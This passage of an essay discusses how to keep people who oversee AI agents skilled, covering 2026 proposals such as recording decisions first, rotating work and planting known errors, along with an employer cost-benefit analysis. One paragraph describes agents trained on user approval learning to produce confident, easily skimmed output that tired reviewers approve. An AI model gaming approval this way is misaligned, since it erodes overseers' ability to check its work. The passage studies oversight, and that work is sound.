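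People don't necessarily use help well when they have to press a button to get it. In the data used to train the adaptive agent, participants low in need for cognition opened the recommendation 21 per cent of the time when it was available, while those high in need for cognition opened it 52 per cent of the time. The chess-club players, by contrast, pressed their button more often each week, which harmed their learning.

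Time may be the bigger obstacle at work. A 30-second pause on each of 100 daily decisions takes 50 minutes. An employer could reduce this by adding the pause to one decision in ten, or only to the kinds of decision a person still gets wrong. The adaptive agent's state already includes the information needed for the second option.

### Proposals for people who oversee AI

Several papers from 2026 discuss how to protect the skills of people who supervise AI systems. They offer arguments and draw on earlier research but do not measure whether their proposals work.

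Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are concerned with people who approve the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves. They argue that supervising such agents for long periods weakens the judgement that supervision requires. Among other things, they propose that organisations and developers should:

- have people record their own decision before they see the agent's
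- offer alternatives at important steps, instead of one action to approve or reject
- require people to do the underlying task without AI at regular intervals
- rotate people between work with AI and work without it
- plant known errors in the agent's output, and give a break or retraining to people who miss them
- drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

Experiments support some items on this list better than others. Recording a decision first has had mixed results, and the Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they did almost half their procedures without software. Planted errors are easier to justify as a measurement, because they show directly whether someone is still checking. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge staff, and that people may start adjusting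 their work to suit the measure.

They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, the training will produce more such output. A reward based on users' later unaided answers, like *d* in the Harvard agent, would be harder to earn this way, because making output more pleasing doesn't help users answer correctly on their own.

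One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, often faster than they can follow. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. This reply is reasonable for fast agents but weaker for slower tools that change little. The Japanese endoscopists, for example, kept their unaided skill through three years of using detection software.

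Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records of the agent's reasoning would help, but they reject the objection that these would solve the problem. Like Miller, they think users seldom study explanations in depth, and the nutrition experiments support this. They add that no display can make up for an exhausting shift.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework for human oversight and criticises targets that reward quick acceptance. It calls for deliberate investment in keeping overseers capable, and for a discussion of which capabilities are worth it. Better evidence would help with that choice. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, observes that most earlier research on oversight work proposes requirements without testing them, and that experiments on human-AI interaction are typically short laboratory studies.

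### Whether an employer should pay for skill

Suppose that a tool designed to teach lowers people's accuracy by 2 percentage points while they use it, but raises their accuracy by 10 points when they work without it. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the employer gains only if people make more than one in six decisions without the tool, and few employers expect them to work without it that often.

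The answer changes if mistakes do much more harm when the tool is unavailable. If it is unavailable for one decision in fifty, the teaching version is worth having when mistakes at those times do about ten times as much harm as usual. That could be true of a grid control room during a major failure or a military staff whose network is being jammed, but it is unlikely for a shop ordering stock.

Skilled staff might also catch more of the tool's mistakes while using it, which would be a daily benefit. The Harvard experiments give little support for this, because the people who learned most followed wrong suggestions at least as often as others did. But those measurements come from the practice period, when participants were still beginners, and experts may behave differently.

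Employers may be able to build users' skill without giving up any performance. Contrastive explanations did not detectably reduce accuracy, and the kitchen tips improved results from the first round in which players saw them. Employers could reasonably try such designs before any that make current decisions worse.

Where there is a real sacrifice, the people who decide may be less patient than the organisation should be. A manager who answers for this quarter's results has a low δ, even if the company will need the skill for decades. Staff can also take their skill to a competitor, so the employer that pays for the training may not benefit. Professional bodies and regulators have more reason to be patient, since they care about the skill of the whole profession.

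The value of this kind of support depends on how long the learning lasts. The nutrition and exercise experiments tested people within minutes of their practice, and the kitchen players never played without their tip. Students' accuracy with a slide rule fell within eight weeks, even though they practised every two weeks. The chess-club players who had practised without the button were still ahead weeks later, but they had trained for twelve weeks. Participants in the contrastive experiment had practised on fourteen questions.
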